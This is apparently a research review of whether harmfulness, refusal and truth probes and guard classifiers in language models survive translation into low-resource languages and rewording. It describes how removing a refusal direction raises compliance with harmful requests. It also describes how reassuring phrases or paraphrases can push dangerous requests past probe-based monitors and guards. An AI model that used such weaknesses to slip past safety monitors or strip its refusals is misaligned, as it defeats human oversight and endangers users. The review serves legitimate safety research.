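They also used a more elaborate classifier, based on ten directions, to control the model. The system added the harmfulness direction when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful and removed it otherwise. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, refusal of harmful prompts in low-resource languages rose from 43.9 to 67.2 per cent, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.9 to 12.7 per cent. The method did not require retraining the model itself. With examples from high-resource languages alone,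 it still helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse.

The remaining failures show that a threshold can't be the whole problem. The table divides the harmful prompts that each model still didn't refuse.

| Model | Classifier missed the harm | Classifier caught the harm, but the model still didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen | 32.2% | 67.8% |

Qwen's results in Amharic are the most extreme. The classifier labelled 83.6 per cent of the harmful prompts as harmful, but the model failed to refuse most of those even after the system added the direction. Some of these failures may come from confusion. The AI judge was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals, and a model that can barely write Amharic may struggle to refuse in it.

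The paper's title is also stronger than its evidence. In the text, Aziz and colleagues conclude only that a complete lack of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. This claim is safer because an AUROC of 0.85 is well above guessing but far from the near-perfect separation usual in English.

### What happens with harder comparisons?

Balani and Panda objected in September 2026 that Alpaca prompts differ so much from harmful ones in topic and wording that a probe could separate the two without representing harm. The table shows how their English-trained probe performed with easy negatives from Alpaca and hard ones from XSTest.

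| Language | Tier | Easy AUROC, Qwen | Hard AUROC, Qwen | Hard AUROC, Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | High | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | High | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | High | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | Medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | Medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | Medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
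| Telugu | Low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | Low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | Low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

With easy negatives, the probe worked almost perfectly in every language on Qwen. Switching to hard negatives lowered its AUROC by an average of 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in medium-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. Its AUROC fell to 0.561 in Amharic, with a 95% interval that includes 0.5, so the probe may have done no better than chance there. The pattern was almost the same on Aya-Expanse-8B.

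Resetting the threshold would not repair this kind of loss. If both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the Swahili AUROC of 0.786 means that their averages are about 1.1 standard deviations apart. A threshold that catches 90 per cent of the harmful Swahili prompts would also flag about 56 per cent of the harmless lookalikes. Catching the same share of harmful prompts would mean flagging about 86 per cent of the lookalikes in Amharic and about 0.5 per cent in English.

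Balani and Panda checked two other explanations. The first was poor translation, which they measured with back-translation and chrF. Languages with lower chrF scores lost more AUROC on Qwen (r = −0.75), but without Amharic the correlation weakened to −0.46 and was no longer statistically significant. The resource tier still predicted the loss after they controlled for chrF, with a partial correlation of about 0.7 on both models.

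The second possible cause was the tokenizer. Qwen's tokenizer splits the Telugu prompts into 8.19 tokens for every word of the English original, compared with 1.07 for Mandarin. This fragmentation could weaken the signal that reaches the end of the prompt. Languages with more fragmentation did tend to lose more AUROC, but when the analysis included both fragmentation and resource tier, neither significantly predicted the loss. Hindi doesn't fit a purely tokenizer-based explanation, because Qwen splits it about as finely as Amharic, yet the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.931 on Hindi. Nine languages are too few to separate three possible causes that tend to occur together.

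### Are the hard prompts labelled and translated correctly?

Balani and Panda's description of XSTest contradicts the original dataset. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, then made small edits to produce 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. Balani and Panda correctly use the 200 contrast prompts as their harmful set, but they describe them as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones and call them benign in their abstract.

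This is probably a mistake in the description, not the experiment. The numbers match the correct assignment, and a probe that compared safe prompts with other safe prompts would be very unlikely to reach 0.997 in English. Checking the labels in the code would settle this.

Translation is a more serious concern. Of the 250 safe XSTest prompts, 50 depend on English words with two meanings or on English idioms. One asks where to buy "a can of coke", and another asks how to make one's wife "explode with laughter". A literal translation of the second could sound violent, and a probe that gave it a high score would then be responding correctly to the text it received.

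Translation could also erase the difference between a safe and an unsafe prompt, which is often a single word. *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically* (2026) reports that the translation model NLLB-3.3B sometimes gave English sentences with opposite meanings the same Swahili translation. Balani and Panda used a smaller model from the same family. If it translated "kill a person" and "kill a process" identically, no probe could tell the translations apart, but the average chrF score would barely change.

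Such errors would have to be very common to explain the whole effect. Suppose the probe is perfect, and every mistranslated harmful prompt scores like a harmless one. About 42 per cent of the harmful prompts would have to be mistranslated to bring the AUROC down to Telugu's 0.791. If mistranslation also made the same share of harmless prompts score like harmful ones, about 21 per cent of each group would be enough. Amharic would require 88 per cent of the harmful prompts, or 44 per cent of each group. Mistranslation could therefore explain much of the loss in Telugu and Swahili, but probably not all of the loss in Amharic.

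### What did the probe measure?

Even with perfect translations, the choice of token would limit what the experiment shows about harm. Balani and Panda say that they measured harmfulness, but they took activations from the end of the whole prompt, after the template text, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect whether the model will refuse. In English, the probe may have learned partly to predict refusal. It would then do badly in Amharic if the model recognized the harm but was not about to refuse, which is the explanation that Balani and Panda argue against. Aziz and colleagues also used the final token, so their scores may mix harmfulness and refusal too.

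The second is that Balani and Panda applied their English probe to Amharic without retraining it, so Amharic activations could still contain the information in a different form. On Qwen, they also used layer 13 of 28 for easy negatives and layer 23 for hard ones. They chose each layer because it worked best in English, and English features may transfer less well at one layer than at the other.

### What if native speakers correct the prompts?

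*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of the translation problems. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful questions, then wrote a second version of each with local references and phrasing.

For each language, the team measured the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts along the English direction, and expressed it as a percentage of the gap in English. A uniform downward shift would leave this figure at 100 per cent, because both averages would fall by the same amount. The figure was below 10 per cent for every combination of language and model except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27 per cent. In several combinations it was negative, meaning harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones.

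These results are hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues. Both teams tested Qwen2.5 at a similar size in Amharic and Swahili. Oppong and colleagues found gaps of about −1 per cent for directly translated prompts, whereas Aziz and colleagues found AUROCs well above chance. A small positive gap can produce a high AUROC if the scores vary little, but a negative gap normally can't. The teams used different harmful prompts, and Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages to find their direction, which may make it less specific to English. Neither difference clearly explains the conflict.

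Oppong and colleagues argue that the models understand the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. Their main evidence is that the directly translated and localized prompts differed from harmless prompts in nearly the same way, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 (1 means the same direction). But both versions ask about the same subjects in the same language, and the team compared both with the same harmless prompts, so the two differences could be similar even if the model didn't represent harm. The team also warns that its evidence is correlational and that the heavy fragmentation of Amharic text probably distorts the measurements.

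### Is the refusal direction the same in every language?

Other experiments test whether the mechanism that produces refusals works across languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated a direction from harmful and harmless prompts in one language and tested its effect in 14. They called it a refusal direction, although the formula is essentially the one Aziz and colleagues use for harmfulness.

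Removing the English refusal direction greatly reduced refusals in every language where the model normally refused. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai had the same effect. Adding a direction instead made refusal nearly complete in most languages. The directions were roughly parallel across languages. Yoruba was the main exception. With the English direction added, Gemma still answered 28 per cent of harmful Yoruba requests, down from 58 per cent.

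Wang and colleagues attribute failures outside English to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured this with the *silhouette score*, which compares each item's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the other group, b:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. In Llama, English scored 0.50, Yoruba 0.32 and German 0.22. Yet Llama answered 82.9 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5 per cent in German, so poor separation by this measure can't be the only reason that models answer harmful requests.

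A low silhouette score can also occur with a high AUROC. For example, suppose two groups of activations have 1,000 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the group averages are 4 apart along one direction. The AUROC in that direction is 0.998, but the silhouette score is only about 0.004 because random differences in the other 999 dimensions dominate the distances. Wang and colleagues can therefore find poor separation where Aziz and colleagues find good ranking.

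Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the 2025 study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Answered after adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
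| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Measuring the effect of removing a direction is difficult when a model already answers almost everything. In Bashkir, removing the English direction raised the share of harmful requests answered from 87.9 to 97.7 per cent. The rise looks small, but only 12.1 points were available. Ivanova corrected for this ceiling by dividing the change by the largest change possible:

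Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

Here c is the share of harmful requests answered. For the English direction in Bashkir, Δ is 0.098/0.121, or about 0.81, so the direction had most of the effect it could have had.

Directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik did much worse. The Tajik direction had no measurable effect in Tajik, and removing the Bashkir direction made the model answer fewer harmful requests in Bashkir. But applying the same formula to Ivanova's figures gives the Tajik direction a Δ of 0.63 in Belarusian and 0.30 in English, so Ivanova goes slightly too far in concluding that directions from languages where the model rarely refuses don't reliably affect refusal in any language.

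The correction also magnifies noise when little room remains. In Tajik, a change of one percentage point in the share answered moves Δ by about 0.13, so the 95% interval for that share, from 89.9 to 94.1 per cent, corresponds to a Δ between about −0.26 and 0.26.

Ivanova also compared the directions at other layers. The Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one at the layer used for the main experiment, but became more similar at later layers. The Tajik direction was most similar to the English one at earlier layers. A probe at the layer that works best for English might therefore miss a signal at other layers. These results come from one model. Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native proficiency in any of the three languages.

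A refusal direction that works in every language would not show that the model recognizes harm in every language, because adding the direction to every prompt can make the model refuse without recognizing harm. In Bashkir and Tajik, adding it led the model to refuse more than half of the harmful requests, so the model can refuse in those languages. Ivanova didn't report whether the model also began to refuse harmless requests.

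### How far can the findings be reconciled?

Most of these findings are consistent with each other if the model retains a coarse signal of harm but loses finer distinctions. The model can still tell a Swahili request for help with a violent crime from a request for a recipe, but it has more trouble telling it from a question about violence in a video game. The coarse signal is also weaker than in English, so it often fails to trigger a refusal that the model could otherwise produce.

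On this account, many of the blunt AdvBench requests that models answer in low-resource languages, including the Yoruba and Zulu translations in Ifebi and colleagues' benchmark, are plausibly cases where the model represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse it. The hard-negative results matter more for requests in which one word determines whether the request is harmful, and for estimating how many harmless requests a repaired model would refuse.

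But the coarse signal may not represent harm. A direction calculated from harmful AdvBench prompts and harmless Alpaca prompts could reflect differences in topic and style as well as harm. The harm component could cause refusals in English, while differences in topic alone could keep the AUROC high in Amharic. Aziz and colleagues partly address this by testing on native speakers' translations from MultiJail and on locally written Indonesian prompts. Their best Gemma classifiers had balanced accuracies of 0.933 and 0.902, respectively. But the harmless prompts in both tests came from Alpaca.

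Current evidence doesn't show that a model understands harm as well in a translated request as in English, or that translation removes the information. Aziz and colleagues show that a usable signal often remains after translation, but Balani and Panda show that an English probe fails on translated lookalikes.

### Which experiment would decide?

None of these teams measured both refusals and probe scores on the same closely matched prompts in a low-resource language. To do so, native speakers would write pairs of harmful and harmless requests directly in that language, with similar wording, so that the contrast doesn't depend on English idioms. The researchers would check that the model can summarize each request, then record activations at the end of the request and at the end of the whole prompt. They would also test several layers. The explanations make different predictions for the activations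 at the end of the request:

| Measurement | Harm not represented | Harm represented, but the score is too low | Harm represented in a different form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a probe transferred from English | Near 0.5 | High | Low |
| AUROC of a probe retrained in the language | Near 0.5 | High | High |
| Refusals after adding the English direction equally to every prompt | Rise equally for harmful and harmless requests | Rise mainly for harmful requests | Rise about equally |

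Balani and Panda suggest testing whether adding the direction helps the probe separate harmful prompts from harmless ones again. This can't work at the layer where the direction is added, because adding the same amount to every prompt raises every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Measuring refusals is better, since the model might start refusing harmful prompts at a smaller added amount than harmless ones.

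Testing Amharic and Swahili on Qwen2.5-7B would be the best place to start, because Aziz and colleagues, Balani and Panda, and Oppong and colleagues all tested both languages on versions of that model and reached different conclusions.

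## Do probes for truth and honesty survive rewording?

Truth probes usually lose accuracy on statements that have been translated or that contain typos or odd word order, even when researchers retrain the probes on the altered text. Putting a stock phrase such as "simply put" before an answer lowers accuracy only slightly or not at all. The evidence on ordinary paraphrase is weaker because the experiment with the most dramatic result lacks an important control.

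### What a truth probe learns

Researchers fit a truth probe to a model's activations on statements labelled true or false, and the probe can use any difference between the two groups. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" is a much more common sentence than "Paris is the capital of Peru", so a probe could separate them by how likely the wording is rather than by whether they are true. If most of the false statements were about chemistry, the probe could use the topic.

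A probe could also rely on how familiar a statement is to the model. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge. When a model produces a falsehood from an association it learned in training, its internal processing resembles correct recall, so a probe might score a familiar falsehood as true.

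Familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions, so many of its false answers are familiar. Using activations from Qwen2-7B, Cho, Wu and colleagues (*The Confidence Manifold*, 2026) separated its correct and incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.93. When they asked the model whether each answer was correct, the AUROC was 0.48, no better than guessing. Answer length alone gave only 0.54, although true and false answers could still differ in other aspects of style.

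A statement's truth is also different from a speaker's honesty, since a model playing a character may say false things without intending to deceive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that a standard truth probe performed close to chance on a test with "anti-factual personas". The probe did much better when it used the token that ends the speaker's turn instead of the last token of the statement. Adding chat formatting and more varied training questions brought one version to at least 0.975 on the persona tests. A probe can therefore fail because of where researchers take the activations and what they train it on, as well as because of the model.

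### Typos, word order and translation

Haller and colleagues ran the broadest test of truth probes, with over 2,000 probes on ten models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals (the True-False dataset), and question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA and two other benchmarks, MMLU and OpenBookQA. They compared three methods:

- a linear probe on the activations at the last token
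- a small neural network on the same activations
- P(True), which asks the model whether the statement is correct and uses the probability it gives to "correct"

The table describes the effects of each change on the neural-network probe for Llama 3.1 8B, using the True-False statements.

| Change | How they made it | Perplexity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 1 to 5 random character edits | Rises | Falls roughly in proportion |
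| Punctuation noise | A stray mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters | Rises | Falls roughly in proportion |
| "Yoda speak" | Clauses in an unusual order | Rises | Falls roughly in proportion |
| Translation | Machine translation into French and Spanish | No measurable rise | Falls more sharply |
| Negation | A grammatical negation that reverses the statement's truth | No change | No change |

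**Perplexity** measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the i-th of N tokens a probability of pᵢ, based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a statement probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The statement's perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If a typo lowers the last probability to 1/2,048, the perplexity rises to 16.

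Haller and colleagues use perplexity to estimate how unlike the training data a statement is. They checked this measure with OLMo, a model whose training data is public. Across the altered versions of the True-False dataset, perplexity correlated at −0.69 with how often the statements' six-token sequences appeared in that data.

They also retrained the probe on each altered version of a dataset, so a lower score suggests that true and false statements have become harder to separate in the activations themselves. But they chose the layer that worked best on the original text and kept it for the altered versions, so this test would not detect a signal that translation had moved to another layer.

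On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. As perplexity rose, AUROC fell with a slope of −0.64 for P(True), and −0.43 and −0.46 for the two activation probes. The paper's text and tables assign these last two slopes to opposite probes. The neural-network probe's slope was steeper on MMLU, at −1.76.

These slopes are useful for comparing conditions but hard to interpret on their own. The paper calls them standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor can't go below −1, and several of these do. The slopes also depend on how much perplexity rises. If typos raise perplexity less in a larger model, the same loss of AUROC produces a steeper slope. This could partly explain why Llama 3.1 70B appeared to be the least robust model, with a slope of −1.53 on True-False and −5.30 on MMLU.

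Not every model showed the decline. For Gemma 3 4B, the neural-network probe's slopes were within one standard error of zero on all four datasets. This may mean the probe is robust, but slopes can also be flat because a probe's score starts low and can't fall much further. For that reason, Haller and colleagues excluded Llama 3.2 1B, whose AUROC was only 0.59 before any changes, from their comparison of model sizes.

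Their finding that probes are more fragile on some subjects than others has a similar problem. AUROC fell fastest for medicine, three history subjects and law, which are also the five MMLU subjects with the longest questions, so length may explain more of the difference than how well the model learned each subject. Probes also don't seem to be more robust on questions the model can answer. When the team kept only MMLU questions that the model answered correctly, the probes started with higher scores but declined at least as fast.

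### Does translation cost more than typos?

The probes survived rewording in the Llama 3.1 8B experiment. Translation reduced AUROC more than the other changes did, although it had no measurable effect on perplexity. The paper plots these results without listing an AUROC for each change, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

Perplexity is a poor way to compare familiarity across languages, so the result may not show that translation damages the representation of truth even when the text is familiar to the model. Suppose the French version of the four-token statement has eight tokens because the tokenizer splits its words more finely. If the model predicts the four extra tokens with near certainty, the perplexity falls from 4 to 2, even though the model assigns the whole statement the same probability as before. The extra tokens could therefore hide the fact that a translation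 is less familiar to the model.

Translation errors could also contribute to the drop. If mistranslation reversed the truth of 5 per cent of the statements, and the researchers kept the original labels, even a perfect probe's AUROC would fall to about 0.95. Haller and colleagues report no human check of the French and Spanish versions. The statements are simple and both languages have plenty of training text, so errors could explain a small drop but probably not a large one.

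Negation is a useful check on sensitivity because it changes a statement's truth but few of its words. The retrained activation probes did just as well on negated statements, although P(True) did worse. In earlier work that Haller and colleagues discuss, truth probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. These results suggest that true and false statements are still separable in the model's activations after negation, but not necessarily along the direction the original probe uses.

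### Models trained to give false answers

The largest reported effect of paraphrase comes from *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026). For each of five models, Zolfaghari trained one copy on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and another on plausible but false answers, then used a linear probe to distinguish the activations of the "honest" and "dishonest" copies. This tests whether the probe can detect the effects of training on false answers, not whether it can detect a model deliberately hiding the truth.

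The table gives the probe's AUROC on TruthfulQA, on MMLU, and on 106 held-out TruthfulQA questions reworded in three ways. The ranges for Gemma 2 2B cover three training runs.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
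| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.55–0.57 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Zolfaghari concludes that the probe depends heavily on the wording of the questions. But the rewording experiment includes no score for the original versions of the same 106 questions, so it can't show how much of the drop in score came from rewording.

New questions alone are unlikely to explain the drop, because AUROC fell by at most 0.02 when Zolfaghari kept all versions of a question out of the probe's training data. The high MMLU scores also count against that explanation, but they make the paraphrase result harder to believe. The probe worked on exam questions about physics and world history but nearly failed on TruthfulQA questions with a few synonyms swapped in, even though the exam questions differ far more from the original TruthfulQA questions. The three kinds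 of rewording also had almost the same effect. With 106 questions, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of at least 0.04, so the differences between them are too small to distinguish from noise.

The models may have changed between experiments. Zolfaghari fine-tuned each copy with an adapter, a small set of added weights, and warns that the adapters in the paraphrase test may have had different settings because the original computing environment was lost. If the probe was trained on activations from models with the first adapters and tested on activations from models with the second, it might have failed on the unaltered questions too.

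In another control, Zolfaghari trained two more adapters on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The honesty probe may therefore have learned to recognize which adapter was in use. Zolfaghari found that the honesty direction had little in common with the direction that separated the control adapters, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because each pair of adapters may differ in its own way. A difference between adapters should also be detectable however the question is worded, which is another reason to doubt that rewording caused the whole drop.

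### Adding a phrase before the answer

Cho and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a much smaller change to the wording. They took the correct and incorrect answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions and made four new versions of each by adding "The answer is:", "To be precise," "In other words," or "Simply put," to the beginning. In Qwen2-7B's activations, the variance between answers was about 17 times the variance between versions of the same answer.

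That ratio makes the probe look more robust than the experiment can show. They calculated it in a small subspace chosen because it separates correct from incorrect answers, so correctness was bound to account for much of the variance. The openings also leave every word of the answer unchanged, including the last token, which supplies the activations, so the experiment is closer to a test of added text than of paraphrase.

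The AUROC is more informative. A probe trained on the original answers scored 0.926 on reworded answers to unseen questions. Cho and colleagues call this a 7.2 per cent drop, but they compare it with a score of 0.998 on the training questions. On unaltered answers to unseen questions, probes for the same model scored between about 0.91 and 0.94, so the openings had little or no effect.

The probes did much worse on new datasets. For eight models, probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets. On a fourth set, HaluEval, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rank incorrect answers above correct ones. A probe retrained on HaluEval reached 0.99, but its direction was almost unrelated to the TruthfulQA direction. Training on several datasets at once raised the average on unseen datasets to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned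 models.

The wording of the question can also matter. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) asked two models to judge whether statements were truthful, once with "Yes" and "No" as the possible answers and once with "True" and "False". They then trained linear probes to predict the model's answer from the statement alone. The probes largely succeeded for truthfulness, but changing the wording of questions had mixed effects. Because the probes predicted the model's answers, including its mistakes, the results are evidence about how stable those answers are, not whether they are correct.

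### Probes for high-stakes conversations

A probe for monitoring a chatbot has to handle whole conversations instead of short factual statements. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to recognize conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples in English, French, German and Hindi, with varied lengths, tones and styles. The researchers trained probes on one part of this data, such as one language, and tested them on others. None of these differences significantly affected accuracy.

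This is encouraging evidence that a probe can work across languages, but the test is easier than translating a fixed set of difficult prompts. The researchers removed examples with ambiguous stakes and measured overall accuracy without checking whether the verdict on each prompt stayed the same. The set also included no low-resource languages, where harmfulness probes have had the most trouble with closely matched prompts.

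The probes also worked on text from other sources. Using activations from Llama 3.3 70B, the main version averaged an AUROC of 0.916 over six outside datasets, far better than a classifier based on word statistics. It must use more than vocabulary, but single words can still cause errors. It labelled a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and the label changed when the team deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "responsible money laundering" could cause the opposite error. These examples come from about 100 prompts written to challenge the probe, so they don't show how often such errors occur in normal use.

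Harmfulness probes have a similar weakness. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that these probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend using their probe as a first filter, because it caught only 43 per cent of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The best language-model monitor caught 55 per cent but needed far more compute. In their combined system, the probe scores every conversation, and those with scores near the median go to the language-model monitor. This can correct some of the errors that single words cause. But if a reassuring phrase lowers the score of a dangerous request far enough below the median, the system does not send it to the second monitor.

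## Do screening classifiers judge meaning or wording?

Guard models respond to both meaning and wording, to widely varying degrees. Rewording an answer often flips the verdicts of older open guards, and one recent multilingual guard blocks most harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai. The strongest general-purpose models, used as guards, hardly change their verdicts when someone rewords or translates a request. Many of the failures look like shortcuts learned in training. If a style or script appears mostly in harmful examples, the guard comes to treat it as a sign of harm.

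### From text to label

Guard models, which unlike probes read only text, come in two common designs. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) puts a small classification layer on top of a multilingual language model, and this layer outputs one score for "safe" and one for "unsafe". *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a generative guard, which writes its label as a few tokens. The guard selects one of 75 labels, which combine a verdict with a type of harm, and the probability of that label is its score.

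With two labels, the guard turns the raw scores z_safe and z_unsafe into a probability that the text is safe:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_safe − z_unsafe))

If the raw safe and unsafe scores are 2 and 1, p is 0.73, and a guard with a threshold of 0.5 labels the text safe. If a paraphrase lowers z_safe to 0.5, p falls to 0.38 and the label changes to unsafe, which is called a *label flip*. A high p means "safe", the reverse of the harmfulness scores used for probes.

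### How often paraphrases flip a label

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from a hate speech collection, paraphrased each answer, and discarded the paraphrases it judged to have changed the meaning. The *label flip rate* is the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase gets a different label from the original.

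The flip rate was between 36 and 75 per cent when a guard first scored an answer as clearly unsafe (0.25 or below), but below 1 per cent for all six guards when the first score was clearly safe (0.75 or above). The clearly unsafe groups were probably small, since one guard's rate of 35.71 per cent matches 5 flips in 14 answers.

A set counts as flipped if any of its paraphrases flips, so the flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases in each set. If paraphrases flip independently, a flip rate of 50 per cent means that about 7 per cent of individual paraphrases flip in sets of 10, or about 3 per cent in sets of 20. Flip rates from studies with different set sizes are therefore not comparable.

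### Do the paraphrases mean the same?

The paper opens with two refusals that Pinneri and Louizos call semantically equivalent. The guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Both are harmless, so labelling the second one unsafe is a mistake, possibly caused by the word "unsafe". But the two refusals differ in meaning, because the second implies that the request was unsafe and the first gives no reason.

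Other pairs have the same problem. "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which allows some people in. A stiff sentence about people returning to their "national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country", a familiar taunt, so the drop in its Llama Guard 3 score from 0.50 to 0.02 may be right. The classifier failed more clearly when a call to exclude mentally disabled people from society became a recommendation made "for their own protection". The proposal was just as discriminatory, but its score rose from 0.26 to 0.87.

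Pinneri and Louizos tested their judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64 per cent of the pairs it accepted were close paraphrases according to those ratings. The precision of over 90 per cent in the main text applies only when the judge must be at least 98 per cent confident to accept a pair, and at that threshold it finds fewer than 7 per cent of the true paraphrases.

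The 64 per cent figure is probably too low for the experiment itself, because only about a quarter of the test pairs were close paraphrases. The judge accepted 57 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. If 80 per cent of Qwen's rewordings were faithful, about 96 per cent of those the judge accepted would be faithful at the same error rates. But unfaithful rewordings are harder to spot than unrelated sentences, so the true figure is likely to be lower. With many paraphrases per set, even a few bad ones can noticeably raise the flip rate.

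### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to score paraphrases alike, without any human labels:

1. Collect an answer and its accepted paraphrases.
2. Let the guard score each one, giving p₁ to pₙ.
3. Choose one target score, p̂, for the whole set.
4. Adjust a small set of added weights to reduce the average distance from the target, (1/n) Σ|pᵢ − p̂|.
5. Repeat with other sets, calculating new targets as the scores change.

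The difficult step is choosing the target score. Suppose a guard scores five paraphrases 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. Training it towards their mean, 0.52, would teach it to call all five safe, although it labelled three of them unsafe. The training objective doesn't correct this because it rewards only consistency, and a guard that scores every text 0.99 is perfectly consistent. In the experiment, averaging raised scores until some guards no longer scored any paraphrase as clearly unsafe. Flip rates fell, but so did accuracy on BeaverTails, a collection of answers with human safety labels.

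The alternative is a *skew-aware* target. It converts each score to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and uses the quartiles to check whether the scores have a long tail on one side:

- If a few scores are unusually high, the target is the 25th percentile.
- If a few are unusually low, the target is the 75th percentile.
- If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is slightly below the middle, such as the 40th percentile.

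In the example, two high scores form the tail, so the target is 0.25 and the guard learns to classify the whole set as unsafe. The rule usually sets the target near the larger cluster. This is risky when the outlier is a paraphrase whose meaning became harmful, because training then raises its correctly low score.

### What the training improved

The table shows flip rates before and after skew-aware training, grouped by the label the guard gave the original answer. The last column gives accuracy on BeaverTails.

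| Guard | Flips, original labelled unsafe | Flips, original labelled safe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |
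| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |

All six guards flipped from unsafe to safe less often, but five of them flipped from safe to unsafe more often. ShieldGemma's improvement means little because its accuracy on this two-way choice stayed below chance (50 per cent).

Pinneri and Louizos report a larger gain, a 58 per cent reduction in variability. That figure averages the flip rates for answers with clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe scores, and those rates can improve without any label changing. For example, dividing every log-odds value by 5 moves a score of 0.98 to 0.69, from "clearly safe" to "ambiguous", but the label stays "safe". This kind of rescaling lowered ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate for ambiguous answers from 50 to 3 per cent. When answers are grouped only by label, as in the table, the average flip rate for unsafe answers falls by about a third.

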